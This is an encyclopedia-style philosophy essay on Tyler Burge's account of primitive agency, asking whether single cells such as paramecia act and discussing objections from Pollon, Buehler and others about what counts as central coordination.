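# Primitive agency: action as coordinated behavior of the whole organism

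## Why look for action below intention

Primitive agency is the American philosopher Tyler Burge's term for action by organisms that lack intentions, beliefs and even perception. The idea belongs to the philosophy of action, which studies how the things an agent does differ from the things that merely happen to it. Most work in that field starts from adult human beings, but Burge starts from much simpler organisms and holds that even some single cells act.

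*Paramecium* is a single-celled organism that lives in fresh water. It swims by beating thousands of cilia (short hairs on its surface), and when something touches or heats it, it often swims backward, turns and sets off forward again (Brette, 2021, *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a "Swimming Neuron"*). A current can carry a paramecium the same distance in the same direction, but only the swimming looks like something the paramecium did.

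The other contrast is between a person walking across a cold room and a person shivering in it. Both move by means of their own muscles, but walking is something a person does, and shivering is not, or not in the same sense. So action cannot simply be movement that comes from inside the body. An account of action has to distinguish swimming from drifting, and also distinguish the self-produced movements that are actions from those that are not.

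For the person, philosophers have a ready answer. It does not carry over to the paramecium.

### The belief-desire account of action

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, Elizabeth Anscombe's work of 1957 and Donald Davidson's of 1963 established a "standard conception" of action. On this conception, intentional action is fundamental, and anything else that counts as an action does so through its relation to an intentional one. Suppose someone intentionally turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is still something she did, because it is the same event as turning on the light. Some philosophers prefer to count two actions here, with the intentional one generating the other, but the unintentional action still depends on the intentional one. The conception also closely links acting intentionally with acting for a reason.

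Davidson added a causal account, which became the standard theory. The woman wants the room lit and believes that pressing the switch will light it, and this desire and belief together cause her hand to move. They also make the movement reasonable from her point of view, because the desire supplies the goal and the belief supplies the means, like premises in an argument. Davidson at first took an intention to be only a desire and belief paired in this way. Later philosophers, notably Michael Bratman, argued that intentions are a distinct kind of state with their own role in planning an action and guiding it while it is under way.

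The mental states must also cause the movement in the right way. Davidson's example is a climber who intends to rid himself of another man's weight by loosening his hold on the rope. The intention unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen. His intention has caused the movement he intended, yet he did not let go intentionally. Explaining what counts as "the right way" has been the theory's most persistent problem.

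Some philosophers deny that an agent's goal causes the action and hold that it only makes the action intelligible. But as Pollon (2019) points out in *Agency in the Natural World*, they want to explain the same sort of case as philosophers who think goals are causes, such as a man going to the fridge to get a drink.

This handles walking and shivering well enough. The woman walks because she wants to get to the heater and believes it is across the room. No such pairing of desire and belief explains her shivering. She may well want to be warmer, and shivering does warm her, but the cold would make her shiver whatever she wanted.

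### What the account leaves out

If a paramecium has no beliefs or desires, nothing it does is intentional under any description. A theory that requires action to be intentional under some description therefore counts neither its swimming nor its drifting as action, and leaves out the difference between them.

How many animals the belief-desire account excludes from agency depends on what it takes to have a belief. In 1982 Davidson held that only creatures with a language have the attitudes that action requires, which leaves human beings as the only agents. Few philosophers go that far, and some ascribe beliefs and desires to an animal whenever that gives the best explanation of its behavior. But simple organisms have trouble meeting even a looser standard, because the account requires a creature to combine what it believes with what it wants and arrive at something to do, not just to be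 in a state that varies with its surroundings. A simpler explanation is also often available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Kim Sterelny's argument that a drive, which need not represent anything, can sometimes explain behavior as well as a desire can. Pollon complains that philosophers who do count dogs and cats as agents usually do so by stretching an account they built for people.

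Daniel Dennett's view offers a way to extend the belief-desire account of action even to the paramecium. He holds that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to a thing when doing so helps to predict its behavior, and "it wants to get away from the heat" predicts a paramecium's behavior tolerably well. But in 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel found that people interpret even the movements of animated shapes in terms of wants and beliefs, so the ease of describing a paramecium this way is weak evidence that it has them. Most defenders of the belief-desire account are realists, who hold that the creature must actually have these states, and that is a lot to claim of a single cell.

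One could also accept the result and deny that paramecia act. This is consistent, but the difference between swimming and drifting would still need explaining, and the explanation would include much of a theory of simple action under another name. A milder position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that the belief-desire account covers one central kind of agency and leaves room for more basic kinds, which then have to be defined. Harry Frankfurt and Brian O'Shaughnessy had each described cases of action without intention. In 2009, the year of Burge's first paper on the subject, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a "minimal agency" that extends to bacteria and is based on how an organism maintains itself.

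Philosophers still treat this as unresolved. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that they have tended to use human intentional action as their model when separating activity from passivity, which makes it difficult to say anything positive about more elementary forms. She sets out the classical approach and its limits, then asks what minimal conditions a simpler piece of behavior must meet to be agency, a question close to Burge's.

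### Organisms, their parts and their functions

Burge's answer depends on a distinction between an individual, which is the whole organism, and its subsystems, which are parts with their own jobs. Pollon illustrates this with a person who turns his head toward a noise. His balance organs, muscles and visual system all take part, but he is the one who turns his head. During the turn, his eyes make small, rapid jumps (saccades), which belong to the system that controls his eyes and not to him.

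Burge reserves the word "behavior" for what belongs to the whole individual, so turning the head counts as behavior but a saccade does not. Behavior may be active or passive, and only active behavior is action. Burge counts shivering and coughing as passive behavior, since the person shivers or coughs but is not acting. His usage is narrower than that of scientists, who ordinarily speak, for instance, of the behavior of plants, as Burge does not.

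A reflex is a quick, fixed response to a stimulus. In the classical reflex arc, a signal runs from a sense organ to a muscle by a short path, as when a tap below the knee makes the leg kick. Burge says that in relatively complex animals this path does not go through the central nervous system. This is imprecise, since the knee-jerk path bypasses the brain but runs through the spinal cord, which is part of that system. His point is that a subsystem can produce the kick by itself, so he does not count the reflex arc as the individual's behavior.

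Burge uses "representation" more strictly than many others do. Coliva (2012), in her *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity*, explains that he means a state that by its nature has conditions for being correct or incorrect. If someone sees a plate as round, for example, the perception is accurate if the plate is round and inaccurate if it is oval. An amoeba's state also changes with the light, but on Burge's view a scientist can explain the whole response without asking whether that state is accurate, so the amoeba registers the light without representing it. Ruth Millikan, by contrast, finds an elementary kind of representation in single-celled organisms. Whether paramecia act without representing anything therefore depends partly on facts about paramecia and partly on how strictly one defines "representation". Pollon sensibly concludes that an account of basic agency should neither require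 representations nor rule them out.

On Burge's view, a trait's biological function is the effect for which natural selection favored it, a contribution to surviving long enough to reproduce. He distinguishes function from accuracy. A review of his work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of an animal whose predator detector goes off too often. Many of the alarms are false, but if running from them makes the animal stronger and more agile, they may improve its fitness. A state can therefore be useful even when it is inaccurate, and a paramecium's swimming can serve a function even though nothing in the cell is accurate or inaccurate.

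Paramecia and amoebae, the organisms Burge mostly has in mind, are eukaryotes, meaning each cell keeps its DNA in a nucleus. Bacteria are prokaryotes, which have no nucleus and are usually far smaller.

### Burge's project

Burge, who teaches at the University of California, Los Angeles, is best known for arguing that the nature of most thoughts and perceptions depends on the thinker's surroundings as well as on what is in the thinker's head. Davidson directed his doctoral dissertation at Princeton. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he has sought throughout his career to understand where human minds resemble those of other animals and where they differ.

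That aim set Burge against what he calls hyper-intellectualization, the habit of demanding, as a condition for some capacity, intellectual abilities that the capacity doesn't require. He first made this criticism in 1975, about David Lewis's theory of convention, and he has pressed it hardest about perception. P. F. Strawson, for example, held that a subject can single out a body only if it can represent general principles for counting it as the same body over time. Burge replies that an animal can single out a body just by perceiving it. Its visual system determines the body's shape and position from the pattern of light on the retina, and the animal doesn't carry out this process or know anything about it. If Strawson were right, babies and most animals would perceive nothing. Burge finds the same mistake in the philosophy of action, where the conditions for animal action have been modeled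 on the intentional actions of adult language users.

Burge first published his alternative in *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009), an article in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. He used the material again a year later in "Biological and Methodological Backgrounds", the eighth chapter of his first monograph, *Origins of Objectivity*. Pollon notes that the relevant passages are mostly word for word the same. In outline, an organism acts when its central capacities coordinate the behavior of the whole organism. The natural norms of the article's title are standards of good and bad functioning that apply to an organism whether or not it knows of them.

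Burge's book is about perception, which he regards as the place where representation begins, and only about fifteen of its roughly 550 pages concern agency. He needs agency because he explains perception partly by what it is for. Organisms were eating, finding their way about and escaping danger long before any of them could perceive. Perception later served these activities by letting animals represent goals, obstacles and threats. The activities also help determine what a perception is about. The same pattern of light on the retina could come from many different arrangements of things, and psychologists working out which of them an animal perceives give weight to those that matter to its basic needs and pursuits. If the pursuits themselves required perception or belief, this explanation would be circular. Burge therefore needs a kind of agency that comes before perception, both in evolution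 and in the order of explanation.

Burge charges others with over-intellectualizing, but Wolfgang Schwarz accuses him of "hyper-intellectualism about everything except perception." Schwarz says that Burge ties belief to propositions and abstract logical reasoning with hardly an argument, and that *Origins of Objectivity* does not discuss desire at all. If this is fair, Burge has created some of the gap below intentional action himself. A philosopher with a less demanding idea of belief could use beliefs and desires to explain the actions of rats, and perhaps fish, without primitive agency. The objection is strong for such animals but much weaker for the paramecium, because it would require attributing beliefs and desires to a single cell.

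Burge returned to action in *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022), where he again takes perception to be the most primitive type of representational mind, as he had in the article *Perception: Where Mind Begins* (2014). The book's fourteenth chapter is "Perceptual-level Conation and Relatively Primitive, Perceptually Guided Action", conation being the philosophers' word for wanting and striving. It seems to cover the subject that Schwarz found missing in 2010, which is what moves an animal that perceives but may not reason. Such an animal is a level above the paramecium, whose swimming is not guided by perception. The book's abstract and list of chapters give no sign that Burge has revised his view of the lower level, so that view should still be judged by the texts of 2009 and 2010.

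## What Burge requires for primitive agency

On page 331 of *Origins of Objectivity*, Burge grounds action in "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism," and adds that this behavior issues from "the individual's central behavioral capacities, not purely from subsystems." The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes the passage as Burge's notion of agency, and Pollon devotes a chapter to what it could mean. Several of the terms in the passage have a special sense.

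### The terms of the characterization

"Functioning" means the behavior serves a biological function. Nearly everything Burge discusses meets this condition. Swimming takes a paramecium to food, and shivering keeps a mammal warm. The condition presumably applies to kinds of behavior rather than to each instance, since a heron that strikes at a fish and misses has still acted.

Behavior is "by the whole organism" when it belongs to the organism and not just to one of its parts. Not every part has to move, so a cat that lifts one paw while the rest of it stays still is acting. Pollon observes that the phrase is, strictly speaking, redundant, since behavior in Burge's sense already belongs to the individual.

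Burge calls behavior "coordinated" only if it issues from central capacities, which either coordinate subsystems or work together with "their peripheral realizations." A fish chasing prey might illustrate the coordination of subsystems, since it has to use its eyes, fins and trunk muscles together to pursue one target. When a person closes her hand on a cup, the muscles of her forearm are the peripheral realization of a central capacity to grasp. Burge's sense is narrower than the ordinary one, which also covers many bodily processes that he does not count as action. In a cough, for example, the chest muscles build up pressure against a closed airway, which must then open abruptly at the right time. Pollon concludes that coordination is not a separate condition, because on Burge's view a behavior is coordinated only by issuing from central capacities.

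An account of action might require coordination without requiring a center. *On Action and Integration* (2025) examines a proposal of this sort by the philosopher John Hyman, who explains action by how an agent's subsystems integrate their operations. The paper objects that, unless the kind of integration is specified further, the proposal counts too many mental changes in a person as that person's own doing. It proposes giving the integrating role to executive functions, the capacities people use to plan, switch between tasks and restrain themselves. Burge could not adopt this solution, because he needs a kind of coordination that a paramecium might have.

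Burge's account therefore depends mainly on the phrase "central behavioral capacities", which he does not define. As a rough guide for large animals, he says that the central nervous system controls the central processes and not the peripheral ones. A paramecium has no nervous system, so "central" cannot just refer to a place in the body. Buehler, in *Guidance of Visual Attention*, takes up the same problem in Frankfurt's terms, as the difference between processes that an individual guides and processes that occur without its guidance. He conjectures that central structures integrate and coordinate an individual's subsystems and need not be psychological. If he is right, an organism without a mind could have them. Pollon argues that no biological reading of "central" draws the line between action and other behavior where Burge wants it, though Burge's examples make clear where that is.

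The word "purely" in the passage's last phrase, "not purely from subsystems," means that Burge excludes a process only when subsystems produce it by themselves. An action can still depend on subsystems from beginning to end, as swimming depends on muscles that have their own functions.

### Examples before definitions

Burge calls the passage a "schematic account" and says it "is not a definition." A definition would state conditions that every action meets and nothing else does. He claims only that his formula guides his thinking and "helps unify the examples."

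Burge begins with examples of behavior he takes to be "inherently active," including hunting, swimming, eating, mating, navigating and caring for young, and then looks for what they have in common. Since swimming is on the list, a paramecium's swimming counts as action, at least to begin with, just as a fish's or a person's does. We can make that judgment without first working out the cell's physiology.

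Burge even doubts "that there is an independent criterion for whole-individual agency." When he judges an amoeba to be active in eating, the fact that it is eating seems to him to matter as much as any fact about coordination. He thinks anatomy and physiology can sometimes help to identify a central capacity, but not always.

The account seems slightly circular. If eating is active because it comes from central capacities, and a capacity counts as central partly because it produces activities like eating, then the formula alone cannot settle a disputed case. Burge's general view of concepts makes this less worrying. He holds that people can recognize instances of a kind long before anyone can state what makes them instances. They propose criteria, then revise the criteria and the examples together as they learn more about the kind, with experts having more say. Some of the original examples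 may turn out to be mistakes. On this view, the passage on page 331 is an early step in an inquiry, though Pollon objects that an account so open to revision is very hard to refute.

Burge's list is open to challenge. He assumes that "we" judge swimming and eating to be active, but Pollon cites research showing that people readily ascribe agency even to the wind, the sun and the ocean. Untrained judgment is evidently a poor guide to where agency stops. Burge has a partial answer, because zoologists also use eating, mating and navigating as categories when they study whole animals, whereas no comparable science attributes intentions to the wind.

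Pollon also helpfully suggests that Burge's category of action is like camouflage, which many lineages evolved separately and by different means. A moth and an octopus hide in different ways, and biologists need no common ancestor or mechanism to class both as cases of camouflage. Similarly, a paramecium swimming with cilia and a fish swimming with muscles can both be acting. But all camouflage has an obvious common element, because it makes an animal hard to detect. Actions are supposed to be alike in issuing from central capacities, so the vagueness of that phrase matters more than Burge's modesty about definitions suggests.

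### Two questions to ask of any process

On Burge's characterization, a process counts as primitive agency when it belongs to the individual, rather than only to one of its parts, and comes from the individual's central capacities. Burge's examples sort as follows.

| Process | Does it belong to the individual? | Does it issue from central capacities? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming, eating, mating, navigating | Yes | Yes | Action |
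| Shivering, coughing, sneezing, freezing in fright | Yes | No | Passive behavior |
| Reflex arc, eye saccades, muscle spasms, growth | No | Does not arise | Not behavior |

Of the active examples, mating is the hardest to apply to single cells. Pollon assumes that cell division is their counterpart of mating and so counts as action. But division looks at least as much like growth, which Burge does not count as behavior. Conjugation, in which two paramecia attach to each other and exchange genetic material, is closer to mating. A defender of Burge would do better to use conjugation and leave open whether division is action.

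The passive examples are just as useful to the organism as the active ones. Coughing and sneezing, for example, clear the airways. They count as passive because of their source. Burge describes them as "operations of peripheral systems" that "are not normally products of coordination with central behavioral capacities." He says "normally" because a person can also cough on purpose, for instance to attract someone's attention, and that cough is active. The two coughs may sound the same, so whether a particular cough is an action depends on how it came about.

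It is harder to see why shivering belongs to the individual and a knee-jerk does not, since the person controls neither and a fairly simple mechanism produces each. Burge relies here on what people ordinarily attribute to individuals. He says that muscle spasms, saccades and the firing of neurons "are normally not imputed to individuals." We say that a man is shivering, but that his leg kicked. Ordinary speech is an unreliable guide, though, because we also say that a child has grown, and Burge does not count growth as the child's behavior. Belonging to the individual must therefore mean more than being something we can say of it. Pollon objects that stretch reflexes typically involve several opposing muscle groups and help to keep an animal upright, and we readily say that the animal corrected its posture. If Pollon is right, some reflexes should move from the bottom row of the table to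 the middle one. This would be awkward for Burge's use of "behavior," but it would not make any reflex an action.

Burge offers a more principled criterion than ordinary speech. According to Phillips and Block, in *Debate on Unconscious Perception*, he holds that a representation belongs to the individual, in the standard case, when its content is available to "central, coordinating agency." Pollon finds the same idea in Burge's treatment of reflexes, which are not available to such agency. This makes central capacities relevant both to whether a process belongs to the individual and to whether it issues from those capacities, so the two questions need to be distinguished. Perhaps a process belongs to the individual when the individual's central capacities could take it over, and issues from those capacities when they actually produce it. That reading fits coughing very well, since people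 can stifle a cough or produce one, but it fits shivering badly, because hardly anyone can shiver at will.

A process in a subsystem can also produce something that belongs to the individual. Burge says that a visual perception is the animal's own, although the animal takes no part in the processing that produces it. Action is similar, in that swimming is something a fish does even though the firing of the motor neurons that causes it is not.

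### Freezing in fright

Burge's oddest example of passive behavior is freezing in fright, as a deer does in headlights. He calls it a "Schreck reaction," from the German word for fright, and says that its function is to shut down the individual's central behavioral capacities, which would make it behavior that serves to stop the animal from acting. The label is confusing because ethologists use a similar German term for a different response, in which fish flee from a chemical that an injured fish has released.

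Research on freezing has also moved away from Burge's description. In *Freezing revisited*, Roelofs and Dayan (2022) propose that a frozen animal is gathering evidence about the threat and preparing to fight or flee if necessary, rather than being in a passive state of fear. They suggest that its stillness also helps to conceal what it is about to do. This seems much more like a cat crouching before it springs than like a sneeze. If they are right, at least some freezing is probably active by Burge's standard, because the animal is holding still as part of a coordinated response to danger.

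Burge's description better fits tonic immobility, the unresponsive stillness that some animals enter when a predator has seized them. The simplest explanation is that it is a reflex triggered by intense touch and pressure. Replacing his example with this one would weaken his account only slightly, since he allows that examples can be wrong. But the difference between the two examples means that one can't tell whether an animal is passive just from its stillness.

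### How a paramecium eats

Burge has to show that his distinction makes sense for an organism without a nervous system. He makes a start with how a paramecium eats. It takes in food through an opening on one side of its body, which leads to a gullet. Burge picks out several processes that differ in how much of the organism they involve.

The paramecium rotates its body so that its mouth faces the food. Burge treats this as part of eating, which he describes as a unitary process involving the whole organism. The cell has no neck or arm, so it must move its whole body to bring its mouth to the food. The rotation is therefore behavior of the whole organism, and Burge considers it active.

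The gullet then expands to let the food in. Burge attributes this expansion purely to a subsystem, even though it is a necessary part of eating. Similarly, when a person eats an apple, they pick it up and bite off a piece, and later the muscles of the esophagus squeeze the piece down into the stomach. Nobody could eat without that squeezing, but it isn't something the person does, so an action can include processes that are not themselves actions.

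Burge contrasts both of these with protein transfer, in which proteins pass through the cell's membranes. It also keeps the paramecium alive, and one could loosely call it feeding. But Burge says it does not engage "the unified behavior of the whole animal," because it can go on at the membrane whichever way the cell is facing and whether or not it is swimming.

The example makes the distinction easier to grasp, but its biology is doubtful. Pollon describes paramecia as filter feeders that eat more or less continuously. As the cell swims, its beating cilia and the movements of its internal skeleton draw water over its surface, and the current carries food into a groove that leads to the mouth. If paramecia usually feed this way, they do not usually find a morsel and turn to face it, so the movement that best supports Burge's case is not typical of how they eat.

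A defender could appeal to swimming, which also moves the whole cell and brings it into contact with food. That seems enough to keep the contrast with protein transfer. A less clear case is a paramecium that stays in one place while the cilia around its mouth sweep food in. The sweeping looks like the work of a subsystem, much as the expansion of the gullet does, yet the paramecium is certainly eating. Burge's list of active behaviors, which includes eating, suggests that this is action, but his formula suggests that it isn't, because it requires behavior by the whole organism.

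Burge also does not identify any part of the paramecium that coordinates its movement as a nervous system would. He relies on its body moving as a unit, which is not obviously the same as being centrally controlled.

### What primitive agency does not require

The paramecium example does not mention any state of the cell that could be accurate or inaccurate. Primitive agency therefore does not require representation. It does not require intentions either, since to intend something is to represent something one is going to do. Fulda, in *Natural Agency*, gives an independent reason for separating agency from cognition. If agency required cognition, he argues, we would have to regard bacteria as either mere automata or full-blown thinkers. He thinks they are too adaptive to be automata, but their responses are not open-ended enough for them to be thinkers. He instead defines agency as a capacity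 to respond to affordances, the opportunities an organism's surroundings offer it. Like Burge, he wants to describe what the whole organism does without first assuming that it has a mind.

Primitive agency does not require intentions, but it can include them. A woman who walks to the heater because she wants to be warm is also moving as a whole, and her walking also comes from her central capacities. Pollon reads Burge as treating such actions as a subcategory of primitive action. On this reading, her intention is one of the ways in which behavior can come from central capacities.

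Primitive agency does not require awareness either. Phillips and Block report that Burge rejects consciousness as a condition for attributing a perception to the individual. The same must hold for primitive action if paramecia are capable of it, unless paramecia are conscious.

Burge's criteria seem to imply that a sleepwalker can act, even if she intends nothing and is aware of nothing. When she gets out of bed, steers around a chair and opens a door, it is clearly she who crosses the room, and her legs, balance and eyesight have to work together for her to do it. Acting in this sense would not make her responsible for what she does. The case is uncertain, though, because sleep researchers describe sleepwalking as a partial awakening in which some regions of the brain are awake and others are still asleep, and Burge's formula does not specify how much of the center has to take part. The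 sleepwalker also presumably sees the chair, so her case is less primitive than the paramecium's.

Even with so many requirements gone, Burge's notion of agency is much narrower than a very broad sense mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which anything that causes a change in another thing acts on it, as a river acts on its banks. A river does not qualify under Burge's notion because it is not an organism and has no biological functions. Plants are organisms and have functions, but they do not qualify either, because Burge does not credit them with behavior.

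Finally, Burge does not require action to be flexible. He allows that agency at the most basic levels may be "just reaction." Many philosophers, by contrast, do not count a response as action if it is rigid, that is, if the same stimulus always sets off the same movement whatever else is going on. On Burge's account, a knee-jerk is not an action because a subsystem produces it alone, and it would still not be one if the kick varied unpredictably from one tap to the next. And if an organism always turned and swam off in exactly the same way when something touched it, the sameness would not show that only a part of it was responding.

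This seems right as far as it goes. How rigid a response is depends on how it relates to the stimulus, whereas Burge is asking how it relates to the individual. He makes the point slightly less clear by calling shivering and coughing "reflexive." He must mean that peripheral systems run them. If he meant that they are passive because they are inflexible, he would be relying on the condition he has just given up.

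But giving up flexibility also has a drawback, because in larger animals it is some of the best evidence of central coordination. When a dog finds its usual path blocked and takes another, it is hard to believe that a single reflex pathway is responsible. A response that never varies provides no such evidence, so a skeptic could say that a paramecium's turn is a reflex too, and that it involves the whole organism only because the organism is a single cell. Burge has to reply by appealing to the unity of the movement, but a movement can be unified without anything central producing it.

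## Whether central coordination can be told apart from other control

Burge gives only a rough guide to what makes a capacity central. In larger animals, central capacities correlate with control by the central nervous system. He thinks one can begin to make "analogous points" about a paramecium.

Pollon takes the analogy literally. If a dog's center is its central nervous system, some part of a paramecium should be its center, and biologists should be able to identify it. He considers each candidate and argues that none lets Burge distinguish central coordination from other kinds of control.

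### The center of a single cell

The obvious candidate for a single cell's coordinating center is the nucleus. Its genes determine which proteins the cell makes, and the cell needs proteins for nearly everything it does. Swimming therefore depends on the nucleus, but so do digestion and the passage of materials through the membrane. If dependence on the nucleus makes a process centrally coordinated, then every behavior of a single cell is an action. Pollon sees a worse risk, that nearly every process in the cell would count as behavior, and therefore as action, because it would be odd to say that an individual's center coordinates a process that isn't the individual's.

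A defender can avoid counting every process as behavior by insisting that some processes plainly don't belong to the individual. For instance, some substances pass through a cell's membrane without the cell using any energy, and continue to do so after it has died. Nobody would count that among the things a paramecium does. This reply distinguishes behavior from other processes, but it doesn't distinguish active behavior from passive behavior.

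It isn't clear how much the mixing matters in single cells. Burge's passive examples all come from animals with nervous systems. If a paramecium has no passive behavior, then all of its behavior is active, but the distinction still holds in animals that have both kinds. Digestion is a more serious problem, because a paramecium does digest food and Burge would not want to call that action.

Pollon also considers a defender who says that supplying a process with proteins is not the same as controlling it. This seems right, since a water company supplies every business in town without managing any of them. On this view the center should be whatever controls movement directly, and that is not the nucleus. When light strikes certain swimming algae, sensors in the cell membrane set off reactions that let charged particles into the cell. Their rising concentration changes the beat of the cell's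 flagella (long, whiplike hairs), and the cell turns. The nucleus does not steer the cell from moment to moment, though it helps regulate how responsive the cell is, and these algae have a daily rhythm that strongly inhibits light-directed swimming at night, even under a lamp.

The remaining candidates for the center are the membrane and the cytoskeleton, a mesh of filaments that gives the cell its structure and, in cells without a rigid wall, can change its shape. Pollon objects that these structures do not directly control cell division, which he counts as an action, and that they control much that isn't action, including digestion and the transfer of proteins. The first objection is weak, because Burge need not count division as action. The second is much stronger. The membrane that makes the cell turn also regulates what enters and leaves it, so merely pointing to the membrane does not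 distinguish turning from the movement of substances in and out of the cell.

Pollon concludes that control in single cells is "diffuse", with many parts contributing at any one time.

### The center of an animal

Pollon argues that the analogy fails even for the case Burge started from, animals with a central nervous system. This system, made up of the brain and spinal cord, is involved in almost everything an animal's body does. The hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain, controls shivering, and parts of the brain stem control coughing and sneezing. Breathing, sweating and swallowing also depend on the central nervous system, as do growth and the small eye movements that Burge does not count as behavior. Even a stretch reflex such as the knee-jerk runs through the spinal cord. If control by the central nervous system made behavior active, shivering would be an action.

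Burge says only that the correlation is rough, so he can allow exceptions. Pollon replies that such caveats make little difference when the criterion doesn't separate active from passive behavior. Shivering and coughing are Burge's own standard examples of passive behavior, and even a rough criterion should classify those correctly.

Pollon then tries narrowing what counts as the center to fit Burge's examples. Leaving out the spinal cord excludes the stretch reflex, and leaving out the hypothalamus and brain stem excludes shivering, coughing and sneezing. This leaves the cerebral hemispheres, the large upper part of the brain, and classifies the examples as Burge wants. But the hemispheres do most of the brain's visual, auditory and motor processing, as well as its planning, and this work typically involves representations. Pollon concludes that Burge can draw his distinction only if agency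 depends on representation. Primitive agency was supposed not to require representation, and the paramecium would no longer count as an agent.

The table shows whether each of Pollon's four candidate structures controls each of six processes. "Yes" means that it does, which would make the process central, and a dash means that single cells do not have the process.

| Process | Burge's classification | Nucleus | Membrane or cytoskeleton | Central nervous system | Cerebral hemispheres |
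|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimming | Action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Eating | Action | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shivering | Passive behavior | – | – | Yes | No |
| Coughing | Passive behavior | – | – | Yes | No, unless deliberate |
| Stretch reflex | Not behavior | – | – | Yes | No |
| Digestion | Not action | Yes | Yes | In part | No |

The weakest step in this argument is from the hemispheres to representation. The structures that control swimming in a mammal use representations, but it doesn't follow that the representations make the swimming an action. A bank's head office runs on computers, yet banks had head offices before computers existed. Burge could say that central capacities happen to use representations in a mammal but not in a paramecium. He would then have to describe what the two sets of capacities have in common, and the hemispheres don't help him do that, because a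 paramecium has nothing like them. So Pollon is right that the anatomical analogy fails, but it fails because the cell has no counterpart to the hemispheres.

Pollon anticipates the objection that he has considered only mammals. Spiders and reptiles navigate and look after their young without a mammal's prefrontal cortex, the region that scientists associate with planning. He replies that in simpler nervous systems, the parts that produce active behavior are less anatomically separate from those that produce passive behavior, so Burge would have even less basis for distinguishing the two.

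Burge could also retreat to the claim that the most primitive agents are animals that perceive. But he wanted primitive agency so that something would be in place before perception, and he would have to give that up. The claim wouldn't even separate the examples of action from the others, since a deer probably has to perceive the headlights to freeze in them.

### The charge of triviality

Burge can answer all of this with his view of concepts, on which both the examples and the criteria can be revised. If none of the cell structures proposed so far fits the examples, the proposals may be wrong, and someone may still find what swimming and eating have in common.

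Pollon objects that this defense would work no matter what biologists discovered. He argues that an account no finding could count against is trivial, because we learn nothing about organisms from it. He appeals to Karl Popper, who held that some possible observation must be able to refute a scientific theory. Pollon doesn't accept everything Popper said, but he thinks a theory about living things should at least become suspect when it fits badly with what biologists find.

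Pollon describes two theories that could also accommodate Burge's examples, to show how little Burge has ruled out. Defenders of the intellectualist theory, which Burge opposes, can agree that swimming and eating are actions, but only in creatures whose beliefs and desires explain them. They can attribute the appearance of action in other creatures to the human habit of seeing minds everywhere. The other theory counts any movement as action if it is causally independent of outside forces, which would probably include movements of plants, and possibly of electrons. Pollon notes the irony that this theory may classify Burge's passive examples better than Burge does, since shivers and sneezes have obvious external causes. Defenders of each theory can define "central capacities" in their own way, and each theory conflicts with something Burge insists on.

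But Pollon's charge goes too far here, because Burge's account cannot be compatible with both theories if each rejects something he insists on. Burge is wrong if the intellectualists are right that paramecia do not act, and also if electrons act. A list of examples plus a promise to revise it would fit every theory, but Burge also claims that some action requires no representation, and that coughing and growing are ordinarily not action.

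Pollon's objection is stronger if it is that Burge provides no way of finding out who is right. Long before chemists knew what gold was, people could settle whether a nugget was gold by weighing it, heating it or trying to dissolve it. There are no such tests for whether an amoeba acts when it engulfs its food, as long as the judgment that eating is active is itself a large part of the evidence. Burge's account is not trivial, but it is incomplete where people most disagree with it.

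### A role instead of an organ

In searching for a nucleus or a brain region, Pollon assumes that a center has to be one structure. Burge never says this, and Pollon concedes in a footnote that the argument "does not entirely succeed" if Burge only means that action requires some form of unification or integration. Pollon can reply that Burge names a single system where he is most specific about biology, and that if any sort of integration is enough, far too much qualifies, including digestion and the daily rhythm of a cell.

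Burge names a single system only as a rough guide to larger animals, and he says that anatomy does not always settle what is central, so his naming just one matters little. A center could be defined by what it does, as camouflage is, whatever it is made of. The center of a paramecium might then consist of several parts that together do for the cell what a brain does for a dog, and diffuse control would be no objection.

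The main difficulty is that "coordinating the subsystems" is too broad a description of central coordination, because it also covers digestion. The stomach, pancreas and intestine have to work in the right order, so something coordinates them, but digesting lunch is not something a person does in the way that eating it is.

*On Action and Integration* distinguishes being inactive from being passive. A person is inactive with respect to things that go on without her help, such as her bone marrow making blood cells, and passive with respect to things that happen to her, such as her skin getting burnt. A better description of the center would have to separate action from both. Digestion is clearly a case of inactivity. Shivering is harder to place, because it also goes on without the person's help, but Burge still attributes it to her.

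A defender of Burge might say that the distinction between central and peripheral control is real but has borderline cases. Pollon agrees that such cases are inevitable in biology, and asks only that an account sort most cases. The defense works for breathing, which usually runs by itself but which a person can hold or speed up. Shivering remains a problem because Burge presents it as a clear case of passivity. The defense also does little for single cells, because a distinction with borderline cases still needs clear cases on both sides, and Burge gives no clear case of passive behavior in a cell.

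### Executive control

Denis Buehler has worked out what a center does in much more detail, though only for human beings. In *Agential capacities* he separates the task of explaining how activities come to be flexibly coordinated toward a goal from that of explaining why this coordination is the individual's own.

A common answer to the first part is a feedback mechanism, which compares what is happening with what should be happening and corrects the difference. But thermostats and the hormone system also have feedback mechanisms, and neither amounts to an individual guiding what it does. The philosopher John Bishop tried to exclude such cases by requiring that the mechanism connect to the individual's "central" states. Buehler objects that Bishop never specifies what "central" means. Burge's theory of action also relies on the word without explaining it.

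In *Explicating agency*, Buehler uses Burge's formula as a clue to what guidance looks like. An individual who guides an activity typically coordinates her parts both at a given moment and over time. She also draws on information from many sources and compensates for interference. His example is a birder searching the trees for a robin. She keeps an image of the bird in mind while holding still, uses the direction of its song to decide where to look, and ignores distractions. But if there is a loud bang behind her, it draws her attention. Shifts of attention, like coughs, can therefore be active or passive, and psychologists have studied both kinds of shift in detail.

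Psychologists distinguish a fast system, which takes about 120 milliseconds to shift attention to whatever stands out, from a slower one, which takes about 300 milliseconds and responds to a person's goals. Buehler argues that it is a mistake to call the slow system the center. When someone is looking for a green diamond among red ones, the green one stands out, so the fast system helps the search. The slow system can also interfere with a search. In experiments he cites, people kept a red shape in memory for a later test while they searched a display for a tilted line. They took longer and made more errors when an irrelevant red shape appeared in the display, even when they knew it was a distraction.

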